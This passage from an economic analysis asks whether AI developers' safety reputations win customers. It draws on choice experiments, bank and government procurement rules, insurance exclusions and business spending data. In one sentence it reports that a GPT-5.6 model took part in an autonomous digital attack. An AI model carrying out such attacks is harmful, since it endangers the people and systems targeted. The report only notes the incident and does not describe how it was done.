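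These are substantial sums, and respondents would pay more to protect sensitive conversations. They valued keeping reviewers out at $9.45 for ordinary tasks and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. But respondents spent no real money in the experiment, and only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, although more than 80 percent said they were concerned about how developers use their conversations. About 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on what they wrote. The experiment also presented each feature as a fact, whereas a real customer has to believe the developer's promise. It therefore measures what privacy is worth to people who are sure of getting it, which is probably more than a developer with an ordinary reputation could charge.

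In a choice experiment on 11 ethical principles for AI, privacy came first and non-maleficence, meaning the avoidance of harm, came fifth. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, recruited 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants imagined dealing with AI in medicine, banking or education, and chose 11 times between two systems, each designed to follow four of the principles.

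The difference was small. The experiment's estimates imply that about 52 percent of people would choose a system that protects privacy over an otherwise identical one that avoids harm. Avoiding harm mattered more to participants when they imagined themselves as patients and less when they imagined applying for a loan. This fits the earlier evidence from aspirin, where buyers paid more for quality when the possible victim was close to them. The largest group of participants, 47 percent, had almost no preference among the principles. Carroll and colleagues included neither price nor performance, so their results can't show what anyone would pay.

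Certification might make it easier to see how careful a developer is. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) tested a "trustworthy AI" label in three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 people. In the first two, participants read about an imaginary system that screens job applications. Those who saw the label trusted the system more and were more willing to use it, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and by more than 2 in the second. A label that listed the requirements for trustworthy AI increased trust more than a plain one.

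The third experiment used a more representative British sample and added systems that recommend music and television series. The label's effect on willingness to use the system fell to about half a point, and it was no larger for decisions about jobs than for recommending songs. People who had seen a labeled system also trusted an unlabeled one less. In a real market, that loss of trust would help careful developers at the expense of careless rivals. But the label was fictional and participants could not check whether a system deserved it, so a careless developer that obtained the same label would presumably have gained just as much.

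Trust may bring a developer more customers without allowing it to charge them more. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something for an AI service. Among those willing to pay, however, trust was not clearly related to how much they would pay. The study measured trust in AI in general, but if the same holds for trust in one company, a careful developer should expect more sales at the usual price. Those extra sales can still pay for safety work if the usual price is well above cost.

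Buyers weigh these features against price, which was the main reason for 38 percent of the choices in Zou's experiment. *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, reports an experiment with 1,989 Americans in which interest rose sharply when a service was free, although privacy also affected demand. If a careful developer's costs force it to charge for something a rival gives away, it may need a very good reputation to keep its users.

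*Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2025) is a registered plan to test more directly whether people would accept a higher price or a weaker model to get a provider they prefer. About 5,000 Americans would each make ten choices among assistants that differ in provider, price and model quality. The main comparison is between private companies and public institutions, so even this study would not isolate the effect of a private developer's reputation for safety.

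People give safety more weight when they aren't choosing a product to buy. In Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries compared ways of regulating AI and generally put safety ahead of innovation. Someone can hold that view and still buy the most capable model without contradiction, because one customer's purchase barely changes the risk of a catastrophe, while a rule that binds every developer could reduce it considerably.

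## What procurement rules and regulated sectors require

To meet supervisors' expectations and comply with privacy laws, banks and hospitals have to check an AI supplier before buying a model and keep a record of what they find. These checks are better evidence than surveys of which kinds of safety affect purchases, because a developer that fails one can lose the sale. They also give a careful developer its best chance of a growing advantage, since passing one customer's review might make the next one easier.

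### One purchase from proposal to renewal

When a department of a bank wants to use a model, for example to draft replies to customers' complaints, it describes what the model will do and the bank decides how risky that is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, suggests in a framework for its examiners that each use be judged by the consequences of failure and the amount of human oversight, not by how advanced the model is (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By this test, a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen might count as low risk if the bank used it only for drafting. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of American banks, also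 have new questions and risk tiers for AI.

Next, the bank sends the developer a questionnaire about its finances, legal compliance, security and handling of incidents. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), which four industry groups wrote after a meeting of banks, regulators and suppliers that included Anthropic, describes this process. Established suppliers have built up compliance staff over years of selling to banks. Newer suppliers often don't know what banks have to ask, so they answer badly even when they have nothing to hide. Experience therefore helps a developer get through this stage faster, but a careless developer can gain it too.

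Lawyers then negotiate who may see the bank's data, whether the bank can audit the supplier, and who pays if something goes wrong. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, so few companies supply leading models that banks can't credibly threaten to switch suppliers, and they often fail to get the test results or audit rights they want. A developer that volunteers this information could save the bank time, but one that refuses may still make the sale.

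Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a company that handles patient records for a hospital must sign a contract promising to protect them. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched health care products in January 2026, and both were willing to sign such contracts. OpenAI named the hospital chain HCA Healthcare among its first customers, and Anthropic named Banner Health. The law keeps out developers that won't sign, but it gives a hospital no reason to prefer one of these two over the other.

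Before the bank uses the model, specialists who had no part in choosing it check whether it is fit for the job. Supervisors have long given banks guidance on this validation, but OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a revision issued with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers have to work out the rest for themselves. The OCC's later framework does cover these systems, but it sets no requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. ("Super intelligence" is now the OCC's term for AI in general, following a presidential order.)

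A careful developer's published tests probably save a bank the most time during validation. Validation is hard because developers change their models often, and even an honest supplier may be unable to explain how its model reaches an answer. A long system card at least gives the bank's specialists some test results to start from, though they would have more reason to study those on invented answers than those on biological weapons.

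The bank then runs a pilot, for instance on last year's complaints. This gives the bank its own evidence, so the developer's general reputation matters less from then on. If the pilot goes well, the bank approves the model for that use. Other departments may then find it easier to adopt. But Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may assess each new use separately and reassess after any material change, which could include a new version of the model. Approval of one model therefore does not automatically carry over to the developer's next one.

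When the contract comes up for renewal, the developer has a track record at the bank, and the staff know its product. But Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises customers to resist long contracts and consider using several models. The Consumer Bankers Association wants examiners to ask whether a bank can switch to another supplier during a failure, which would also push banks to avoid depending on one developer. JPMorgan Chase already gives its employees models from both OpenAI and Anthropic through LLM Suite, its internal assistant. A developer can stay on such a bank's approved list for years while losing most of the bank's work to a rival.

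### Where one approval helps with the next

The US government has the clearest system for reusing approvals. Its FedRAMP program reviews the security of a cloud service once, and each agency then makes its own decision without having to repeat the work. When OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise had reached the program's moderate security level, it told agencies that they could review the evidence "without starting from scratch".

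For a time, FedRAMP's rules came close to building in a growing advantage for developers that were already popular in government. In August 2025, the program began prioritizing some AI assistants for review (FedRAMP, 2025). To qualify, a developer had to show demand from at least five major agencies or be recommended by a council of agencies' technology chiefs. Popular developers could therefore get approval sooner, and approval made their products easier for agencies to buy. The other conditions concerned access controls, the separation of customers' data, availability through a government purchasing program, and readiness to finish the review within two months. OpenAI was the first developer to receive priority.

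Its advantage does not seem to have lasted. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, was dropping the rule that an agency must sponsor each new service, and it expected to approve the first three AI services under the faster process in January 2026, according to *AI in action* (GSA, 2025). In late October the search company Perplexity, which is far smaller than OpenAI, became the first to win certification at roughly the moderate level under the full version of that process. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that more companies were on the way. Developers also have to keep passing checks, because from January 2027 an independent assessor must review every security indicator each year, according to *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (EconoTimes, 2026).

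Approval also doesn't seem to let a developer charge more. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed agreements to sell to federal agencies at a discount, according to MeriTalk. In October 2026, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, GSA expanded its agreement with the company. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies will pay 40 percent less to use Claude, with no minimum purchase. Anthropic may hope to earn the money back later, but for now it is offering these customers a discount rather than charging them a premium.

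Cloud marketplaces give private companies a similar shortcut. A bank that has already approved Amazon as a cloud supplier can buy Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, usually with less paperwork than a separate contract would need. But Bedrock also sells models from Anthropic's competitors, which benefit from the same shortcut.

Banks don't yet have a shared list of approved AI suppliers. They send nearly identical questions to the same companies, and the Consumer Bankers Association proposes a "common app" that supervisors would recognize. More than 4,000 American banking organizations have to check their suppliers. If answering each one took a developer 20 hours, answering them all would take 80,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people. A company as large as Google could easily afford that, but a startup could not. A shared form would reduce the work for everyone and take away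 part of the established suppliers' advantage.

The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, is in early talks about a similar scheme, in which a body would certify technology suppliers after voluntary checks (Lucy 2026, *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*). Mittal (2026), in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, objects that a certificate can't account for the risks of a particular bank working with a particular supplier. Each bank would still need to do some checks itself, and a developer could still benefit from having worked with that bank before.

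Federal supervisors also want banks to give less weight to the length of a supplier's record. In September 2026 they proposed new guidance on outside suppliers, summarized in Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Some banks had read the existing 2023 guidance as a warning against newer suppliers. Under the proposal, a bank could decide that a supplier's other strengths make up for a short history. It could also rely on standard-setting bodies or on reviews it shares with other banks. The guidance would not be binding. The public can comment until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

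Even a temporary lead can matter, though. Suppose regulated customers make up a fifth of the market, and one developer wins their approval half a generation of models before its rival. If the two otherwise split all sales evenly, the developer with early approval earns 55 percent of that generation's revenue, 22 percent more than its rival. In the earlier model of two developers, a head start of just over 5 percent was enough to rescue a careful developer whose customers were slow to trust it. But a careless developer could also get this head start, because early approval depends on who finishes the paperwork first.

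### What the checks cover

A good result in any of these reviews is weak evidence about whether a developer is likely to cause a catastrophe. The table also includes ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice.

| Rule or standard | What it covers | Catastrophic safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed US guidance on banks' suppliers | Harm to the bank and violations of law | Only through harm to the bank |
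| OCC framework for examiners | The bank's own uses of AI | Only rare failures in those uses |
| FedRAMP | Security of a cloud service | Very little |
| HIPAA | Protection of patient records | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI risks | Only as far as the company includes it |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Documents, copyright and, for the most powerful models, severe risks | Yes |

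The proposed American bank guidance is the clearest example of a rule that leaves out harm to outsiders. Under the proposal, a supplier is "higher-risk" if a disruption could cause more than a trivial violation of the law or materially harm the bank's finances. If a criminal used a model from the bank's AI supplier to attack a hospital in another country, the bank's relationship with that supplier might not count as higher-risk.

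FedRAMP has a similar gap. In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, weeks after one of the models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). FedRAMP's approval covered the security of the service through which agencies use the models, not the risk that a model might attack someone else. The two overlap somewhat, because good security also makes a company's models harder to steal. But a secure service for agencies does not prove that the developer protects its research computers equally well.

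A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has policies for AI risk, has made people responsible for them, and follows its own procedures. The standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. In January 2025, Anthropic announced its certification, a couple of months after Amazon's cloud division did. A company that takes catastrophic risks seriously can include them in its procedures, but a customer can't judge from the certificate alone how well it has done so.

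A buyer as large as the US government could demand more of AI developers. GSA wrote a standard contract clause for AI in 2026, but Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies complained about its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Those disputes concern political neutrality and the kinds of software agencies may use, not preventing disasters.

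Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that bank supervisors fear AI-driven cyberattacks or rogue agents could threaten the whole financial system. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have responded by pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These plans help a bank survive an attack, but they don't lead it to buy from a developer less likely to cause one.

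### Do supervisors or insurers favor better suppliers?

Most of these checks are pass-or-fail. Suppose passing them all costs a developer 4 percent of its revenue, and access to regulated customers adds 8 percent. Every large developer will pay the 4 percent, and once they have all passed, none has an advantage over the others. A developer that spends a further 6 percent on preventing catastrophes still gets the same 8 percent.

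This would change if supervisors or insurers treated suppliers better the further they exceeded the minimum. Supervisors do distinguish between developers by country. Anand and colleagues report that American regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese models. That could help American developers as a group, but it would help a careless American developer as much as a careful one.

The closest thing to a reward for good conduct is a proposal from the Consumer Bankers Association that banks be able to report suppliers that refuse to provide necessary information. Supervisors could use these reports to choose which suppliers to examine, under a law that already lets them inspect some companies that serve banks. Developers that share information would then be less likely to be examined than those that withhold it. However, supervisors have few examiners to spare, and it isn't clear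 which suppliers the law covers. The system would also reward openness only about what banks ask for, which seldom includes safeguards against catastrophes.

American supervisors, however, have moved away from judging banks on reputation. RegAlert's *Bank Supervision* (2026) reports that they adopted a rule in April to stop examining banks for reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will harm a bank, and then removed the term from fifteen guidance documents. A bank may still avoid an AI developer with a bad name for fear of losing customers, but it no longer has to worry that an examiner will criticize it for choosing one.

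Insurers pay for some AI accidents, so they have a financial reason to tell careful developers from careless ones, but so far many would rather not cover the risk at all. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from the technology. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the standard definition, which includes any system that learns from data and can create text, images, audio, video or code. A business would lose the same cover however carefully it chose its AI supplier.

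Other exclusions may name products such as ChatGPT or DALL-E, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. The lists seem to consist of famous examples rather than products with bad records. Courts usually read exclusions narrowly, so businesses may lose less cover than the wording suggests. How common the exclusions will become is still unknown, and Insurance News expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication.

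Some insurers explicitly cover AI, although Fenwick, a law firm, finds exclusions more common. In 2025 Armilla, a startup, began selling insurance through Lloyd's of London that pays when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. An insurer that tests models could charge less to cover the more reliable ones, and the discount could grow as it collected years of claims data. Such pricing would reward service reliability by degree, and is perhaps the best prospect for increasing returns in any of these markets.

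Insurance would do much less to prevent catastrophes. An insurer has no claims history for disasters that haven't happened, so it can't easily tell which developer deserves a discount. And if a policy pays at most $25 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $25 million of damage or $100 billion, so it has no reason to charge more for the larger risk.

### A law that covers catastrophes

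The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on developers, whatever their customers ask for. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for severe risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter lists the risks of biological and other weapons, large cyberattacks, manipulation, and loss of human control.

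Signing the EU's code of practice does little to distinguish a careful developer, because OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all signed it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the law still applies to it. Developers that signed can still differ in how well they do the work, because each writes its own safety framework. But they send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, so a bank choosing between two of them would see only part of the evidence.

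The law could still help a careful developer by making its rivals spend more on safety. In the earlier model, the careful developer's safety costs were 0.03 per period higher than its rival's. When customers were slow to trust it, its average gain from trust was only 0.025, so it never caught up. If the law forced the rival to do a third of the same safety work, the difference in cost would fall to 0.02, and the careful developer would eventually pull ahead.

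This assumes that customers keep trusting the careful developer more. They might instead conclude, as airline passengers seem to, that any company the regulator allows to operate is safe enough. If that halved the possible gain from trust, the average gain would be about 0.013 with slow-growing trust and 0.017 with fast-growing trust. Both are less than even the lower cost of 0.02, so the careful developer would fall behind again.

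## What business spending data show

Payment records show which developers customers choose when several have passed the customers' checks. In 2026 Anthropic, which has done more than its rivals to present itself as careful, overtook OpenAI in number of paying American businesses. A growing advantage from its reputation could explain this, but so could a better product. Most of the spending is on software development, where customers can easily compare products themselves and so may rely less on reputation.

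### Who pays whom

Ramp provides payment cards and handles invoices for American companies. Its AI Index uses the transactions of more than 85,000 of them and counts a company as a developer's customer in any month it pays that developer. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reported that 44.8 percent of these companies paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok models. SpaceXAI's share had risen by 2.2 percentage points in a month, twice as much as Anthropic's, while OpenAI's had not risen.

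OpenAI was far ahead a year earlier. The table gives the percentage of businesses that paid each company. The figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, *Anthropic's breakout month*, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and the October count.

| | Oct. 2025 | Jan. 2026 | Apr. 2026 | July 2026 | Oct. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
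| Anthropic | 14.3 | 19.5 | 34.4 | 43.5 | 44.8 |
| OpenAI | 35.8 | 35.9 | 32.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |

Part of the jump after April may come from a change in how Ramp counts. The June figures in Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* imply that both companies gained about seven points in May alone, although OpenAI's share had just fallen. Ramp revised its method at least once in 2025.

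Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. Ramp (2025) conceded that companies willing to use its software may also be more willing to buy AI. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares Ramp's figure for overall AI adoption, 55.9 percent in September, with a spring Census Bureau survey in which 19.8 percent of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. Ramp's data also miss free tools and AI that comes with other software. Many companies get Google's Gemini as part of their Workspace subscription, so Ramp warns in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) that its figure for Google, then 4.5 percent, is probably too low. Ramp's adoption figures also count a business that buys one subscription the same as one that spends millions.

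Menlo Ventures, the Anthropic investor whose earlier surveys asked buyers for their reasons, estimates each developer's share of business spending on APIs in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. APIs are the connections through which businesses' own software sends requests to a model. Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. Google may still have earned more than before, because Menlo Ventures estimates that total business spending on using AI grew 5.4 times, to $177 billion. If API spending grew as fast, Google's API revenue more than doubled.

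These estimates depend on a small sample. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), Morning Consult surveyed 400 American decision-makers for Menlo Ventures in September. Together they managed a little over $4 billion of AI spending, about 2 percent of the market Menlo Ventures describes. Menlo Ventures also profits if people think Anthropic is winning, and its web page congratulates the company on going public. But Ramp has no such stake and found the same trend in actual payments, so there is little doubt that Anthropic gained on OpenAI, though it is harder to establish why.

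### The case for reputation

Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, written by Kharazian in March 2026, argues that customers were paying for more than performance. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Code and about as good, arguably better on some benchmarks. Businesses often choose the cheaper of two products that perform alike, yet demand for Claude kept growing, and Anthropic had to limit use on every plan because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

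This looks like a price premium, and the shortage suggests that Anthropic could have charged more, but the argument holds only if the two tools are equally good. A programmer who uses one all day learns how often it gets a request wrong or breaks something else in the program, and benchmarks may not measure this well. Customers who preferred Claude Code for such reasons were paying for quality rather than for Anthropic's reputation.

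Later prices don't show a steady premium either. Ramp tracks what a smaller group of its customers pay per million tokens, the pieces of text that developers charge for. In the week ending September 25, 2026, the average was $0.73 for Anthropic and $0.80 for OpenAI. Four weeks later, it was $0.61 for Anthropic and $0.46 for OpenAI. Anthropic went from 9 percent cheaper than OpenAI to 33 percent more expensive. A premium for trust should not appear and disappear within a month, but these averages can't show conclusively whether one exists, because they also change when customers move between a developer's cheap and expensive models.

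New customers provide better evidence that some kind of reputation mattered. By February 2026, Anthropic was winning about 70 percent of its contests with OpenAI for first-time business buyers. These buyers have little experience with either company and presumably rely on what others tell them. *The Great AI Switching*, an online dashboard of Ramp data, dates the turning point to September 2025, when OpenAI's share of first-time buyers fell from 77 to 68 percent in one month. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came months later, so it cannot have started the trend.

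Kharazian notes that Anthropic was popular early on with engineers and with the enthusiasts whom colleagues ask about AI. Recommendations from these people could produce the kind of growth that Fishman and Rob modeled, but the recommendations were probably about capability and service reliability.

Anthropic's early business customers may have been experienced AI buyers more than cautious ones. In TechCrunch's *Anthropic now has more business customers than OpenAI, according to Ramp data* (2026), Kharazian said that Anthropic had already been ahead in finance, technology and professional services, while OpenAI still led among other firms. The sectors where Anthropic led all use AI heavily. In September, 80 percent of Ramp's customers in the information sector and 74 percent in finance paid for AI, compared with 43 percent in health care. Anthropic's lead in finance also seems to fit the reputation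 explanation, because rules require banks to check their suppliers thoroughly. But technology companies face no such rules, and hospitals, which do, were apparently among the customers that still favored OpenAI.

### Coding, capability and fashion

In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $34 billion a year on AI coding tools, out of $77 billion on all AI applications. Spending on AI developers' own coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies share 70 percent of the coding market and one of them is far ahead.

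Reputation should matter less in coding than almost anywhere else. A programmer can give two tools the same bug, run the tests and see which one fixed it. Buyers who can check quality this easily don't need to pay a seller extra to keep its promises. Trust still matters a little, because a coding tool can delete files or expose passwords, but the customer usually notices when that happens.

Menlo Ventures summarizes its findings as "money follows capability", qualified by "for now". Deedy Das, one of its partners, similarly told a Chinese newspaper that the most capable models receive the great majority of business spending because few companies can build them, but that nobody's lead is permanent (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). The timing of Anthropic's growth is consistent with this explanation. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells software developers access to hundreds of models,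 traffic from AI agents tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic's biggest gains among Ramp's customers came in the following months.

Anthropic's good reputation and lead in performance did not persuade most of its customers to pay twice a competitor's price, though. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, Kharazian called it the best model on the market. It cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as its main competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending there. Sol brought in 23 percent of OpenAI's model revenue.

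Customer service is a better place to look for demand for trust, because a chatbot that insults customers or invents a refund policy embarrasses the company that uses it. Kharazian found that customer service and support rose from 0.8 percent of classified AI spending in June to 13.3 percent in October. But customer service departments look likely to choose cheap, fast models over the most advanced ones. If so, they may choose the cheapest developer that is reliable enough, much like the bank that treats security as a pass-or-fail test.

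The market for open models, which anyone can download and run, also suggests that trust works partly as a threshold. Open models handle 19 percent of American businesses' tokens but account for only 4 percent of spending, because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. Chinese models receive 89 percent of the spending on open models, even though large American companies have been reluctant to use Chinese developers' services. A company can run an open model on American computers, which removes much of the worry about who sees its data. Kharazian counts trust, along with products and sales channels, among the advantages that OpenAI and Anthropic have over Chinese developers. Both companies have that trust, so it does little to explain why one overtook the other.

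In March, Kharazian guessed that Anthropic had become "cool". The singer Katy Perry had announced a switch to Claude and a US senator had started using it, both after a public backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Kharazian compared the choice of AI company to the blue and green message bubbles that show who owns an iPhone, which are a sign of identity as much as of technology.

Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon may have helped make it fashionable, and a fashionable company can charge more. In that sense, Anthropic may have profited from good conduct. But a careless company with a likable product could become fashionable just as easily.

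### SpaceXAI's growth

The rise of SpaceXAI counts against the view that business customers demand caution, because the company has no particular reputation for it. Ramp (2025) found that the share of businesses paying xAI rose from 0.6 to 1.5 percent in July 2025. The share reached 4 percent by July 2026 and 6.3 percent by October. It gained 2.2 points in October 2026, slightly more than the 2.1 points Anthropic gained in October 2025, early in its rise.

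Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI is following Anthropic's path. Its good coding tool and popular consumer agent make employees want to use its products at work, and it has far more computing power to draw on. Sales channels may also help. SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) describes a program in which consultants install Grok for businesses and software makers connect their products to it. The program's early phase includes more than 130 companies.

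Most of these new customers still spend very little. SpaceXAI received 2.2 percent of token spending among the businesses Ramp tracks in the week ending October 23, a slightly smaller share than a month earlier. Persuading a company to try a product is much easier than becoming its main supplier, and a poor reputation might still make the latter harder. SpaceXAI might also have grown faster if buyers had considered it careful. Still, its growth is good evidence that a developer can get many businesses to try its products without being known for safety.

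### Does a lead grow?

If returns were increasing, Anthropic would find it easier to win customers the further it got ahead. The history of the API market gives mixed support for this. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* cites earlier Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI had 50 percent of the market in 2023 and Anthropic 12 percent. OpenAI was then the most famous AI company, and it lost its lead within two years. By Menlo Ventures' figures, Anthropic's API revenue went from about a quarter of OpenAI's in 2023 to 1.5 times as much in 2025 and 1.8 times in 2026. Anthropic's lead is still growing, but more slowly than when it was catching up.

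Anthropic's lead in number of customers followed a similar pattern. Among Ramp's businesses, it was 3.8 percentage points in July 2026 and 4.2 in October. A self-reinforcing advantage should have grown faster, unless Anthropic was already running out of businesses to win over.

Most customers have also avoided committing to one company. In spring 2026, 52 percent of the businesses that paid either Anthropic or OpenAI paid both. In October, 44.8 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4 percent, but only 56.8 percent of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent must have paid both. That is at least half of the two companies' combined customers. The share of businesses paying both was 16 percent in January and 8 percent a year before that.

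A business that pays two developers can move work between them without signing a new contract. This weakens the early leader's advantage, but it also means a careless developer could lose most of a customer's business in a day. Kharazian suggested in early 2026 that businesses might be trying Anthropic as a second supplier before settling on one. So far, the overlap between developers' customers appears to have grown.

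The data show less clearly how many customers Anthropic took from its rivals. Ramp reported in May that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. Yet in January about 79 percent of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI, and Kharazian found that Anthropic was growing mainly because OpenAI's customers were adding it as a second supplier. Some of the customers counted as switching may have bought from another supplier first without leaving it. Customers also move to OpenAI. *The Great AI Switching* reports that the share of OpenAI's customers who had started with another supplier rose from 2 to 20 percent in the two years to February 2026.

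In January, about 4 percent of customers canceled at each company. At that monthly rate, a developer keeps only about 61 percent of its customers for a year. If customers trusted Anthropic more, we might expect fewer of them to leave. But many of Anthropic's customers were new, and new customers often leave sooner, so its customers could be slightly more loyal than the equal rates suggest.

Buyers who can easily switch models do so quickly. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models on OpenRouter gained users fast, that their usage settled within weeks, and that many applications used several models at once. Fradkin still thought developers could keep some power over prices, because models differ in their strengths as well as in overall quality. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) warns that OpenRouter attracts the customers who care most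 about price and capability. Large companies that have tested a model inside their own systems probably switch more slowly. An insurer, for example, might stay with a developer longer than these studies suggest, whether that developer is careful or careless.

Customers are harder to lose once they build their own systems around a supplier's tools, and Anthropic was behind on this. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey of the software companies use to build and run AI agents. Of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's platform, 52 made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Among all 162 companies that named a main platform, 33 percent chose OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic, although Google hardly appears in Ramp's count. The samples are small, but they show that monthly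 payments are a poor measure of how much a customer depends on a supplier.

Spending within existing accounts looks more like a feedback loop. Sacra, a research firm, reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent at Anthropic, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Once a company has approved Claude, its employees evidently find many more uses for it. Most of this growth probably comes from the spread of AI agents, which use far more tokens than people do. Menlo Ventures estimates that the whole market grew 5.4-fold in a year, so even a supplier with a constant share would have seen its customers spend much more.

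### A few large customers and falling prices

The top 1 percent of customers provide 80 percent of business revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian describes them as mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. In October, the top 1 percent of businesses buying AI spent a median of about $10,200 per employee per month, while the median business spent $16.32.

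This concentration of spending limits how much revenue a developer can gain from a good reputation among ordinary businesses. Suppose Anthropic's reputation led every customer outside the top 1 percent to spend 10 percent more. Its revenue from businesses would rise by only 2 percent, which wouldn't pay for safety work that costs 3 percent of revenue. The same increase in spending by the top 1 percent would add 8 percent. So the trust feedback depends mainly on a small group of expert buyers, who can test models themselves and negotiate prices. They also know one another, so news of a developer's conduct could reach most of them within days.

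Some of these customers are also competitors. In 2025, when Anthropic was earning $5 billion a year, about a quarter of that came from two coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Cursor has since built its own models from open Chinese models, and GitHub belongs to Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI. Anthropic has become less dependent on any single buyer, but Sacra reports that its five largest customers still provided about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of these customers left over price, Anthropic could lose more revenue than a good reputation brings in from thousands of small firms.

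Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the average price per million tokens had dropped 41 percent from its peak in March 2026, to $0.68. In November, Kharazian reported a further fall of 21 percent in one month. At that rate, a developer that kept its prices unchanged would be 8 percent more expensive than the market after about ten days, which matches the full premium that eBay buyers paid the established postcard seller. Part of the fall comes from customers choosing cheaper models. Some businesses told Ramp that they now make a standard model the default for all employees.

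If rivals cut prices faster than costs fall, a careful developer has less money to spend on safety. Lower prices alone don't necessarily hurt it, since its costs fall as computing becomes more efficient. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI's growth to put more pressure on both leaders.

### Separating trust from capability

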